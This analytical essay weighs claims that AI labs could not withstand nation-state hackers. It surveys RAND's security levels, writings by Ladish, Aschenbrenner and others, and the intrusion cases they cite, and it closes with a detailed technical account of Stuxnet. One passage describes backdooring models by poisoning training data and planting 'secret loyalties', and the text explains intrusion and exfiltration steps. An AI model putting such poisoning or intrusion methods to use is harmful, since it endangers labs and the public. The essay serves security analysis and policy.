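# State cyber operations as evidence that AI labs could not resist nation-state attackers

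## The argument and the security terms behind it

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since at least 2022, writers concerned with AI safety have argued that these companies could not keep their models and research from a foreign government determined to get them. As evidence, they point to what governments and the firms that sell them hacking tools have already done, such as sabotaging an Iranian nuclear plant, breaking into Google, and building spyware that takes over a phone without its owner touching anything. These writers are concerned with top-tier states, the few with the most capable hacking and intelligence services, and most often with China.

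Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Top-tier states have broken into well-defended targets.
2. AI labs have no better defenses than those targets had.
3. States will want what the labs have, at least as much as they wanted what those targets had.
4. So the labs could not resist.

Much of this argument had been made by 2022, when Ladish and Heim wrote in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that most attempts to secure systems as complex as advanced AI had failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project. They expected states to attack for military advantage, for commercial gain, or because they believed that human-level AI would decide the balance of power, and noted that this belief would be a sufficient motive even if it was false. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave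 the bluntest account of the labs' weak security in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, rating it not far above "random startup security". By the summer of 2025, Arnold had published *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, judging that Chinese intelligence services were very likely already targeting American labs.

The reasoning is a comparison, and a line of inequalities shows what holds it up. Write A for the effort that an attacker brings to a target (people, money, time, skill) and D for the effort that the target's defenses demand. A successful break-in shows that A(victim) was at least as large as D(victim). If the lab's defenses are no better, D(lab) is at most D(victim). If the state tries at least as hard, A(lab) is at least A(victim). Then

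A(lab) ≥ A(victim) ≥ D(victim) ≥ D(lab)

and the state gets in. Every link has to hold for the same victim. A victim with poor defenses is of little use here, and so is one on which the state spent more than it would spend on a lab.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Could not resist" is the loose part of the argument. Writers have used it, or something like it, for three different claims:

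- Today's labs would lose. A lab as now run would fail against a priority operation, meaning one to which a state gives large resources because it wants that particular target.
- No company could resist alone. However much a company spent, it would still need a government's help.
- Nobody could resist. No defender could hold out against a priority operation, even with a government behind it.

To show that today's AI labs could not resist nation-state attackers, it is enough that some past victims had defenses as good as the labs have now. Showing that no company could resist them requires a comparison with the best defenses a company could buy or build, which may be far better than any past victim had. The claim that nobody could resist them also covers the most closely guarded government networks, and a single network that reliably withstood operations that a state made a priority would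 refute it.

Aschenbrenner made the first two claims and warned against the fatalism of the third. A reader who commented under Ladish and Heim's post also thought stopping a state probably takes state-level help. Defenders of the claim that nobody could resist include some of the experts whom RAND, an American research organization, consulted for its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### What there is to take

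Model weights, one of the two assets that matter most, are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and monitoring. Copying also saves the thief nearly all of the expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

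Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, small enough to fit in a document or in someone's memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights study, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The report also considers what would have happened if a rival had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, before it was published. The rival would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. It would still have needed its own chips, data and engineers, so a stolen method is worth much less to a small group than to a large state.

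A lab can confine weights to a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that some of the most important methods could leak through an overheard phone call.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Suppose a thief wants a furniture company's customer list. The thief sends a clerk in accounts an email that looks like a supplier's invoice, and the clerk types a password into a false login page. The password gets the thief into the company's systems, a step called entry. The list isn't in the clerk's mailbox, but the thief uses old messages from the IT desk to talk a technician into resetting an administrator's password, which gives the thief wider access. The thief then searches the company's servers, finds the list, which is the asset, and copies it to a computer abroad. This last step is called exfiltration.

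The company could have stopped the attack at any of these points. If logins had also required a physical key, the clerk's password would not have been enough to log in. If the technician had called the administrator back, the trick would have failed. An alarm might have gone off when an administrator's account opened the sales database at three in the morning, and the network might have blocked the transfer of so large a file to an unknown address.

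Professionals divide an intrusion into more steps, in much the same order. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a public talk, Joyce (2016) discussed what most frustrates intruders. At the time, he ran the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, lists Joyce's six phases: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, persistence (securing a way back in), installing tools, moving laterally through the network, and collecting, exfiltrating and exploiting the data. Intruders need to move laterally because the point of entry is seldom where the target keeps its information, as eWeek reported from the talk.

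A defender who stops an intruder after entry loses very little. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* describes such a case at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. The company's systems denied information even to users with a valid login if they had no good reason to see it, and Lockheed reported that the intruders got nothing.

If an attack requires four steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, one attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^4, about 6 percent. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (15/16)^20, about 72 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defender who catches one learns from it, and the attacker may too. Still, persistence greatly improves the attacker's chances, and a state that has made a lab its priority has the resources to keep trying.

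### Ways in and ways out

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could get in, including people and suppliers as well as machines. Ladish and Heim illustrated it with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose paper had 31 authors. Each developer had a laptop and some access to the models. The code ran on rented cloud computers, and the core of the Linux operating system alone contains over 20 million lines of code, any of which might hold a mistake. A browser plug-in could copy a developer's source code, or a caller could persuade the help desk to reset a password. For weights, RAND counted 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 for algorithmic secrets. Spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another, so D in the inequalities is the effort required by the easiest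 way in.

Even a careful victim can do little to prevent some attacks. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so keeping software up to date does not protect against it. Flaws in widely used products are the most valuable because a state that finds one can use it in many operations, though each use risks exposing it. A zero-click attack succeeds without the victim opening or clicking anything.

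In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches a target through software, equipment or services that the target gets from someone else. AI research relies heavily on free software from public repositories. In the post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research guesses that a full list of the software a leading lab uses would be longer than the post itself, and that lone developers maintain many of the items.

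An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and other networks. It prevents ordinary remote break-ins, but people still carry memory sticks, laptops and new equipment across it. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one of its 38 kinds of attack.

An egress limit is a milder measure that restricts what data, or how much, may leave a network. It is promising for weights because they are so large. RAND put the file size of leading models in the terabytes. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection. If the network lets out only one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, which gives the defender much longer to notice it. A ten-page description of a training method, at 100 kilobytes, gets through the same limit in less than a second.

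### Espionage and sabotage

Spies try to copy information and leave everything working, ideally without the victim finding out, while saboteurs try to damage or alter what they reach. Writers who argue that AI labs could not resist state attackers cite operations of both kinds, but success at one does not establish success at the other. An attacker who wrecked machines on an isolated network got in, but would have had to do more to carry terabytes out.

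*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage is a concern because an AI lab could block outgoing traffic to prevent theft and still be exposed to sabotage through the large amounts of outside data it needs for training. An attacker could plant examples in that data that teach the model to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger, which is called a backdoor. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career guide rewritten in 2026, adds "secret loyalties", hidden dispositions that make a model work toward an attacker's goals. RAND's study of weights covers only theft, as its follow-up on algorithmic secrets largely does, so the security levels below describe protection against theft.

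### RAND's categories of attack and levels of protection

The term "state hackers" covers everything from routine phishing campaigns to operations that take many years. To make such differences easier to discuss, RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the category it should stop.

| Attacking operation | People, time and budget | Starting position | Matching level of protection |
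|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Also insiders, with far less money and skill | Syndicates: major infrastructure, no access. Insiders: access to sensitive systems | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
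| OC4: standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, including specialists in human spying and physical operations; a year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5: priority operations of top-tier states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

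The figures are rough markers along a continuum. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times the staff, but the same government may be behind both. Knowing that a state broke into a company therefore does not show which kind of operation the company faced. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations anywhere qualify as OC5.

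RAND also hedged more about SL5, the top level, than about the others. It expected an SL4 system to "likely" stop most OC4 operations, but said only that it was plausible to claim an SL5 system would stop most operations.

Each level adds measures to those of the level below. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. SL3 adds a program against disloyal employees and two independent layers of security. SL4 has four layers and a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data. SL5 has eight layers and a completely isolated network, except for models in use by customers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel set of levels for algorithmic secrets, so a lab can be at one level for its weights and another for its algorithmic secrets.

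On this scale, the claim that today's labs would lose means that they operate below SL5. The claim about companies means that none can reach SL5 without a government, and the claim about everybody means that no organization has reached SL5 or ever will. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. A separate RAND design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, says operators could use proven technology to build a secure facility today for running finished models, if they accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter.

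## Which operations the essays cited, and what they concluded

The operations now most closely associated with this argument, such as Stuxnet and SolarWinds, entered it late. The earliest essay cites no break-ins, and the main 2022 essay relies on a phone hack and two thefts by people who were probably teenagers. A shared list of breaches was circulating by 2022, but the essays did not list many state operations until 2024, when writers were also drawing stronger conclusions. Many of these writers wrote for the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and took an early interest in the risks of advanced AI.

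### From a forecast to a set of cases

Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* to recruit people into security work that could reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR). Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had been looking unsuccessfully for a security expert since February 2018. They expected leading AI projects to face "increasingly sophisticated and well-resourced cyberattacks" from states and others. The only support they gave was that, as far as they knew, this was a common view among people who had studied the question for several years.

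They warned that if skilled security teams did not stop the attacks, a malicious or careless developer, for instance, might get hold of the most advanced AI. They did not say that the labs would lose, and their warning makes sense only if such teams could make a difference. They thought it more likely than not that within ten years organizations working on catastrophic risks would want more than 25 security experts.

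The comments mention Stuxnet only where a reader recommends *Perfect Weapon*, David Sanger's book on cyberweapons. In a comment more relevant to the argument, a reader pointed out that people with a strong government security clearance might learn classified information about repelling state hackers. If so, a private company lacks some of the knowledge it needs, a point Aschenbrenner later used to argue for government help.

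Muehlhauser also kept a shared document of high-stakes security breaches, which Ladish and Heim referred readers to in 2022. They quoted its entry on Chinese hackers who, between 2011 and 2013, targeted more than 100 American drone companies, including major defense contractors, and stole designs. This is close to what the argument needs, an example of a state stealing technical secrets from private firms. But the entry is a single sentence and gives no indication of how well the firms were defended.

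Ladish and Heim drew their main evidence from three other break-ins, under the heading "Reference Class Failures". (A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to help predict it.) One involved Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus could take full control of an iPhone without any action by the owner. It cost states millions of dollars, and some of them used it on human rights activists.

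No state was behind the other two attacks. In 2020, hackers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, got into the company's internal tools, and took over the accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other prominent people. In early 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole source code and information about graphics cards from the chip designer Nvidia, along with 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. Ladish and Heim thought teenagers had probably carried out the Twitter attack, and they saw early signs that teenagers were behind the Nvidia theft too.

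If a few teenagers can break into a company, an intelligence service can too, but their success also suggests that the company was an easy target. Ladish and Heim said that more effort and good security practices could have mitigated the Twitter and Nvidia attacks, or at least made them much more expensive. Those attacks therefore count as evidence against today's labs only if the labs were no better defended, and they don't show what a company could achieve by trying harder. Yet the post treats both attacks, along with Pegasus, as demonstrating that it is "extremely difficult" to secure a modern AI system against a state. Of the three cases, only Pegasus bears directly on states, and it targeted individuals' phones.

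The authors did connect those phones to the labs, writing that agencies in dozens of countries already had tools like Pegasus and could easily use them against people who work on AI. Lapsus$ had often targeted employees' personal accounts to get past the second login step on their company accounts.

They concluded that current measures were insufficient and that an extraordinary effort was worth making. They wanted companies that build advanced AI to be about as secure as national governments. But they acknowledged that states might not target the labs if those states saw artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as too distant to be useful.

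### "An open question"

Readers asked how well an extraordinary effort could protect a lab. One thought that a lab could keep out most attackers, but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, because they had too many ways to get it, such as recruiting an employee or compromising a supplier. This reader expected that treaties or mutual deterrence would be needed to prevent such theft. Ladish replied that whether a lab could stop those states was "an open question right now". He expected that a lab could be secure with the right resources and environment, but said he might be wrong and wanted people to treat the idea as an untested hypothesis.

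Another reader asked Ladish, who co-wrote the post, whether he agreed that no small or medium-sized tech company, and perhaps not even the largest ones, could stop a motivated attacker linked to a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Ladish agreed about ordinary small and medium-sized companies. He thought it was possible for a company to stop such an attacker with extraordinary effort, though that remained to be seen. So in 2022 he declined to claim that no company could resist alone.

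The most detailed comment came from someone who had worked at two of the largest American tech companies. The commenter thought a truly secure company would design, build and run its own hardware, and would write its own software and prove mathematically that it behaved as intended. No individual would have full control of any machine, and every change would need approval from more people than could plausibly be spies. Neither employer went that far. Both trusted Intel and AMD processors, though they ran their own firmware on most of their hardware and had large teams looking for flaws in their own code. The commenter had little hope that AI researchers could protect themselves against hostile states, because security slows a company down and a less careful rival would get ahead.

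Another went further, writing that anyone who uses open-source software, or other outside software not built for security from the start, is "guaranteed to lose". A different person agreed that states are extremely hard to keep out but thought that espionage spreads very little of the research that advances AI. Someone else asked what there was to steal, since outsiders had quickly built their own versions of GPT-3. That was a fair question in 2022, when labs still published much of their work. Ladish answered that publishing norms were slowly changing and that he expected less open publishing as the systems grew more powerful.

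### An interview and a career guide

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published an interview in June 2022 with Nova DasSarma, who ran computer systems and security at Anthropic. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop an advanced, well-funded adversary from stealing data. DasSarma thought that was "kind of right" and gave the example of the iPhone attack, which she attributed to a state she did not name. In theory, an organization could have defended itself by having no phones or giving them no access to anything, but she thought few large organizations could manage either. She added that social attacks work best, such as when somebody pleasant befriends an employee at a party, gets into the building and plugs in a USB device.

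DasSarma and Ladish disagreed about the Nvidia theft. When asked whether Nvidia could have prevented it, DasSarma said "probably not", because the company was so large, and she considered it lucky that nothing like this had happened sooner. Ladish and Heim thought that good practices could have mitigated it. DasSarma and Ladish were both working on security at Anthropic at the time, and they gave their views within weeks of each other. Neither said enough about Nvidia's defenses to show who was right.

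Wiblin concluded from the case that information this valuable will usually be stolen somehow. DasSarma called this a good expectation to have but said it might not be what happens. She was more certain that if somebody produced AGI now, "it would be stolen". She thought that with more time labs could build systems they had proved resistant to such attacks, and she was confident that computer security in general had improved.

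The two also discussed systems that had stayed secure. Wiblin described the keys that help secure the internet's naming system, which nobody had ever stolen, as far as either of them knew. The keys are held offline in a guarded vault that only several people together can open. DasSarma observed that they are small as well as valuable, and that other assets would be harder to protect this way. For example, a lab that serves customers all day cannot keep its model offline.

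Wiblin's other example, the NSA, was a poor one. As far as he knew, nobody had penetrated the agency, but the *New York Times* had reported in 2017 on a security breach there and the secrets that got out. DasSarma explained how the NSA might have kept intruders out, with staff who inspect traffic in and out of its networks and a government that can send armed officers after an intruder.

Jarrah Bloomfield's career review for 80,000 Hours (January 2023) opens with Russian intelligence hackers obtaining about 60,000 emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In March 2016, Podesta received an email warning him to change his Gmail password. A campaign aide called it legitimate, and later said that he had meant to type "illegitimate". Podesta or someone on his staff clicked the link. Bloomfield concluded that security work at important organizations can do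 a great deal of good. He did not claim that such organizations are bound to lose to state attackers, and this case would have been weak evidence for that claim because the campaign's security depended on one typing error.

One commenter under Bloomfield reported that many companies and security professionals explicitly do not try to defend against states. When the commenter described the dangers of a stolen AI model to the security chief of a large tech company, the chief recommended that labs buy insurance. These are anecdotes, but they help explain why a lab that follows good commercial practice may still be unprepared for a state.

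In a second exchange, about air gaps, a former member of the Israeli military with more than six years in information security proposed isolated networks for organizations with powerful AI. Someone objected that specialists in industrial control systems advise against them because staff end up moving data on infected USB drives, and that AI research needs far too much outside data to work in isolation. The first commenter had developed software on an isolated network that dealt with the USB problem by blocking the drives entirely and letting data in only through a set procedure. He added that defenders aim to make an attack very costly and do not need to make it impossible.

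By January 2023, Stuxnet, SolarWinds and the Exchange compromises were all public knowledge. Neither Ladish and Heim nor Bloomfield named any of them.

### The lists of 2024

Ladish returned to the subject in February 2024 with *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. By then he had left Anthropic and was running Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. This time he had better cases, including the theft of many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by Chinese hackers, who got in through the less secure of its many contractors. He stressed that the government had every reason to protect the plans and still failed. Chinese state hackers had also taken 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts,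 relationships and foreign contacts.

He kept the iPhone attack and Lapsus$, noting that the group had also stolen source code from Microsoft and broken into Okta, a company that manages other companies' logins. He added that most state operations are missing from the public record. He said that most of the targets on lists leaked from the NSA have never appeared in any public account of a break-in.

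Ladish concluded from this that advanced states "can compromise almost any target", but choose their targets carefully because replacing an exposed zero-day costs millions of dollars. He guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, well short of the SL5 he thought they needed. He thought states would be able to steal model weights unless something changed, and expected that they already had, though he offered no specific evidence of such a theft.

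He now also thought it "really unlikely" that companies could reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, a firmer position than he had taken in 2022. Much of his reasoning was about what companies would be willing to do, since a company that paid for SL5 would fall behind one that did not. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that some of the research might need five years.

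Some of Ladish's other reasons concerned limits on what companies can do. Only a state can test a lab's defenses the way another state would attack them, because hired testers are not allowed to plant spies or break into suppliers. Governments can also post armed guards and investigate job applicants in ways that employment law prohibits for companies. If money and competition are the main obstacle, though, a law that imposed the same costs on every lab would remove much of that obstacle. Ladish did not think the government could protect the labs alone, since hackers had got into the NSA and the FBI and many of the best defenders worked for tech companies. Still, he called the problem one of the most tractable in AI safety.

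Two months later, on *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he said that the iPhone attack still seemed "kind of magic" to him after years in the field. He thought source code was harder to protect than weights, and plausibly more important. Even defense contractors, who must meet strict government security requirements, get broken into. But he rejected the idea that security work is pointless because everything is vulnerable. He said "the security waterline has risen", as phones and computers now come with much better protection than they did when he was a teenager.

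RAND (2024) briefly lists famous break-ins at American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear program, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft, and concludes that even organizations that "invested heavily in security" have suffered severe breaches. The attacker in the Microsoft case was Lapsus$, which is not a state. For the intelligence agencies, RAND cites the *New York Times* report on the NSA and an article about a trove of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks obtained. Neither headline identifies a foreign government as the thief. The list supports RAND's conclusion, which is about organizations that spend heavily on security and not specifically about state attackers.

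For the study's larger case, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, and looked for a successful real-world example of every kind of attack it considered. When it found no public example, it kept the kind of attack on its list if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified that it had already happened. The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely one operation of a given capacity was to succeed with each kind of attack.

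These scores assume the victim is an average tech company with widely available protections, roughly SL1, so a high score does not show that the same attack would work on a lab at SL3 or SL4. The experts also agreed much less about the most capable attackers, who matter most here, than about amateurs and criminals. They differed most over whether attackers have ready stocks of zero-days, and over side-channel attacks, which pick up information that a machine gives off unintentionally, for example as radio waves.

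RAND gave reasons its estimates might still be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that already has the tools and infrastructure also pays much less for one more attack than an outsider would guess. For a sense of scale, RAND cited press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on such operations.

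Aschenbrenner's list in Situational Awareness (June 2024) is the longest, with fourteen feats, most of them described but not named, followed by planting spies and special forces raids. Several are easy to recognize. Getting into "an airgapped atomic weapons program" fits Stuxnet, and slipping malicious code into updates of software used by tech companies and the US government fits SolarWinds. The 22 million security clearance files are the personnel records from Ladish's talk. Aschenbrenner also lists modifying Google's source code. The headline of the *Wired* article that RAND cites for the Google break-in makes a weaker claim, that the hackers "had ability to alter" the code.

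He attributes the feats to "nation-states (or less advanced actors)", and the qualification is needed. One entry, the exposure of 110 million customers' financial information through heating and cooling systems, fits the 2013 theft from the American retailer Target, which criminals carried out. Another, using a computer's noise to work out where its user is on a video game map, sounds more like a laboratory demonstration than an espionage operation. The list gives a good idea of how many techniques exist, but it contains far fewer examples of what states have done to well-defended targets than it appears to.

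Aschenbrenner concluded that security good enough for AGI "will only be possible with government help". He pointed to Microsoft, which state hackers regularly break into, and to the recent Russian theft of its executives' emails. He also cited an unnamed senior security expert, who estimated that even after a private company's crash program, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought it would take more or less a government project to reduce the chance to single digits. One anonymous estimate is weak support for so large a claim, although it does concern a company doing its best, which few of the past break-ins do. It also implies that a government project could keep China out more than nine times in ten, which counts against the claim that nobody could resist.

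Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably withstand lesser threats, such as ordinary economic espionage, though the labs were far from doing so. Quantitative trading firms, for example, keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. At a lab, perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a particular breakthrough, and the company could vet and monitor them. He thought the labs had to stay ahead of China's current effort, which he believed was not yet at full strength.

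The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites more recent Chinese breaches of Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies.

### A reply to fatalism

In an interview in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued against treating the question as all-or-nothing. His interviewer, Wiblin, put to him the pessimistic case that even if the greatest computer security effort ever made raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, China could easily afford it. Karnofsky replied that a state may bungle anything really hard, and that delay is valuable even if the theft eventually succeeds, because the lab may have a better model by then. He added that a thief at serious risk of getting caught also has to weigh the consequences.

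He doubted that governments have an ability that companies cannot acquire. If the NSA can be secure, he said, a company probably can be too, with a lot of effort. He cited no break-ins and agreed that keeping a state out is very hard. But by his argument, a list of successful intrusions is incomplete because it leaves out how long each one took, what it cost and how close it came to failing.

The table lists the main operations each text cited as evidence. None of the writers claimed that nobody could resist state attackers, although a few commenters came close to saying so.

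| Text | Operations by states or with tools sold to them | Break-ins by others, or by attackers the text does not identify | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019 | None | None | None of the three; predicts attacks |
| Ladish and Heim, 2022 | Pegasus; thefts from drone companies | Twitter; Nvidia | Today's labs would lose; Ladish leaves open whether a company could resist |
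| DasSarma, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, 2022 | The iPhone attack | Nvidia | Today's labs would lose |
| Bloomfield, 2023 | The Podesta emails | None | None of the three |
| Ladish, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, 2024 | F-35 plans; US personnel records; the iPhone attack | Nvidia, Microsoft and Okta | Today's labs would lose; no company is likely to resist alone |
| RAND, 2024 | Iranian nuclear program; Google | Microsoft; US intelligence agencies; US nuclear plants | Today's labs would lose, since SL5 is not yet possible; a company would probably need government help |
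| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, 2024 | Descriptions that fit Stuxnet, SolarWinds, the Google break-in and the US personnel records; Microsoft emails | A description that fits Target | Today's labs would lose; no company could resist alone |
| Karnofsky, in 80,000 Hours, 2025 | None | None | Doubts that only a government could resist |

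## Stuxnet and the sabotage of an isolated nuclear plant

The air-gapped weapons program on Aschenbrenner's list is almost certainly Iran's, and the operation is Stuxnet, malware designed to break centrifuges at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most observers believe that the United States and Israel built it. The plant made low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. It had state backing and no internet connection, but the attackers still reached its centrifuges. Yet Situational Awareness also calls for "fully airgapped datacenters" for training and running advanced models. That advice assumes an air gap is worth having even though states have breached one.

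### The first version: closing valves

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, begin to separate from the heavier ones. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes Iran's model, the IR-1, as an obsolete European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran made up for this by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others. If that raised the gas pressure, another valve let the excess out.

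The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the antivirus company Symantec, found that Stuxnet's makers were working on this version by November 2005 and had released it by November 2007. It took over Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that operate the plant's valves. In Langner's reconstruction of the attack, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop while it closed the valves that let gas out of a cascade, a group of 164 linked centrifuges. Gas kept flowing in, raising the pressure and straining the rotors.

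The program stopped before it wrecked the whole cascade, because engineers would have investigated a disaster. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that the program attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module, perhaps for the same reason.

This version could spread only through infected project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers, so someone had to carry it into the plant on a laptop or a USB stick. In 2007 an unknown person uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, but antivirus companies took about six years to recognize it.

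### Crossing the gap

In 2009 the attackers switched to a version that copied itself from computer to computer. Langner suspects they had lost direct access to people who worked at the plant. Each copy kept a record of the machines it had passed through, and Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* uses these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organizations in several waves between June 2009 and May 2010. In one case, a machine caught the program twelve hours after its makers finished building it.

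NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) identifies the five as companies that supplied industrial systems to nuclear facilities. That fits Langner's explanation of how Stuxnet crossed the air gap. Contractors had weaker security than the plant, and eventually they brought in laptops and USB sticks that they didn't know were infected. The guards didn't stop them, and they connected the devices to the plant's most critical systems.

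Stuxnet is famous for exploiting four zero-days, Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. One of them let it run automatically from a USB stick. Stuxnet also carried drivers (software that works deep inside Windows) signed with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept them as genuine. The two companies were close neighbors, so Symantec thought someone might have stolen the certificates in person.

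Trusted visitors helped the attackers more than rare software flaws did. The dates suggest that the signed drivers and the USB flaw were less important than they look. The earliest copy that Symantec recovered from the 2009 campaign had neither. The first signed driver dates from January 25, 2010, and the first version with the USB flaw from March. Most of the damage that analysts attribute to Stuxnet had happened by the end of January. Two of the four flaws were no longer secret, since other malware had used one in 2008 and a magazine had published the other in April 2009. According to Langner, the program took over the controllers using ordinary product features and no zero-days.

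### The second version: changing speeds

Once on a controller, the new version checked whether it had found the right plant. It looked for a particular Siemens model connected to frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. It then waited about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (here, rotations per second). In the better understood of its two attack routines, it then set them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it set them to 2 hertz and then to 1,064, over 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it repeated the sequence.

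Would that break a centrifuge? Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a preliminary assessment for the same institute, calculated that an IR-1 rotor flies apart at roughly 1,400 to 1,432 hertz. But the program raised the speed by only 0.3525 hertz per second, so 15 minutes added

0.3525 × 900 ≈ 317 hertz.

Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 hertz. From that speed, Stuxnet would accelerate them to 1,324 hertz, which is below the speed that would certainly destroy them. They could still break while accelerating, because a rotor vibrates violently as it passes through certain speeds.

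According to Langner, Stuxnet replayed false readings only in the earlier attack on the valves, although popular accounts usually say it did so in this attack. This time it suspended the controller's normal program, so any display of the rotor speed froze at its last value. The frozen number looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. Stuxnet also hid its code from engineers who inspected the controller. Langner thinks staff who took off their ear protection might have heard the centrifuges slowing down.

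### Damage and discovery

Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the plant. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges, more than a tenth of the total. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year, so Iran lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would in a normal year.

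Stuxnet is a plausible but unproven cause of the centrifuge failures. Albright and colleagues considered a batch of badly made centrifuges as an alternative, though this would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, while Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) puts the delay at several. But Iran's enriched uranium production rose while the centrifuges were breaking. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes the institute's draft conclusion that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the buildup of uranium. Langner argues that the attackers wanted limited damage. In the summer of 2010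 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and 5,000 spares, so destroying every running machine would have gained little. But unexplained failures would make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

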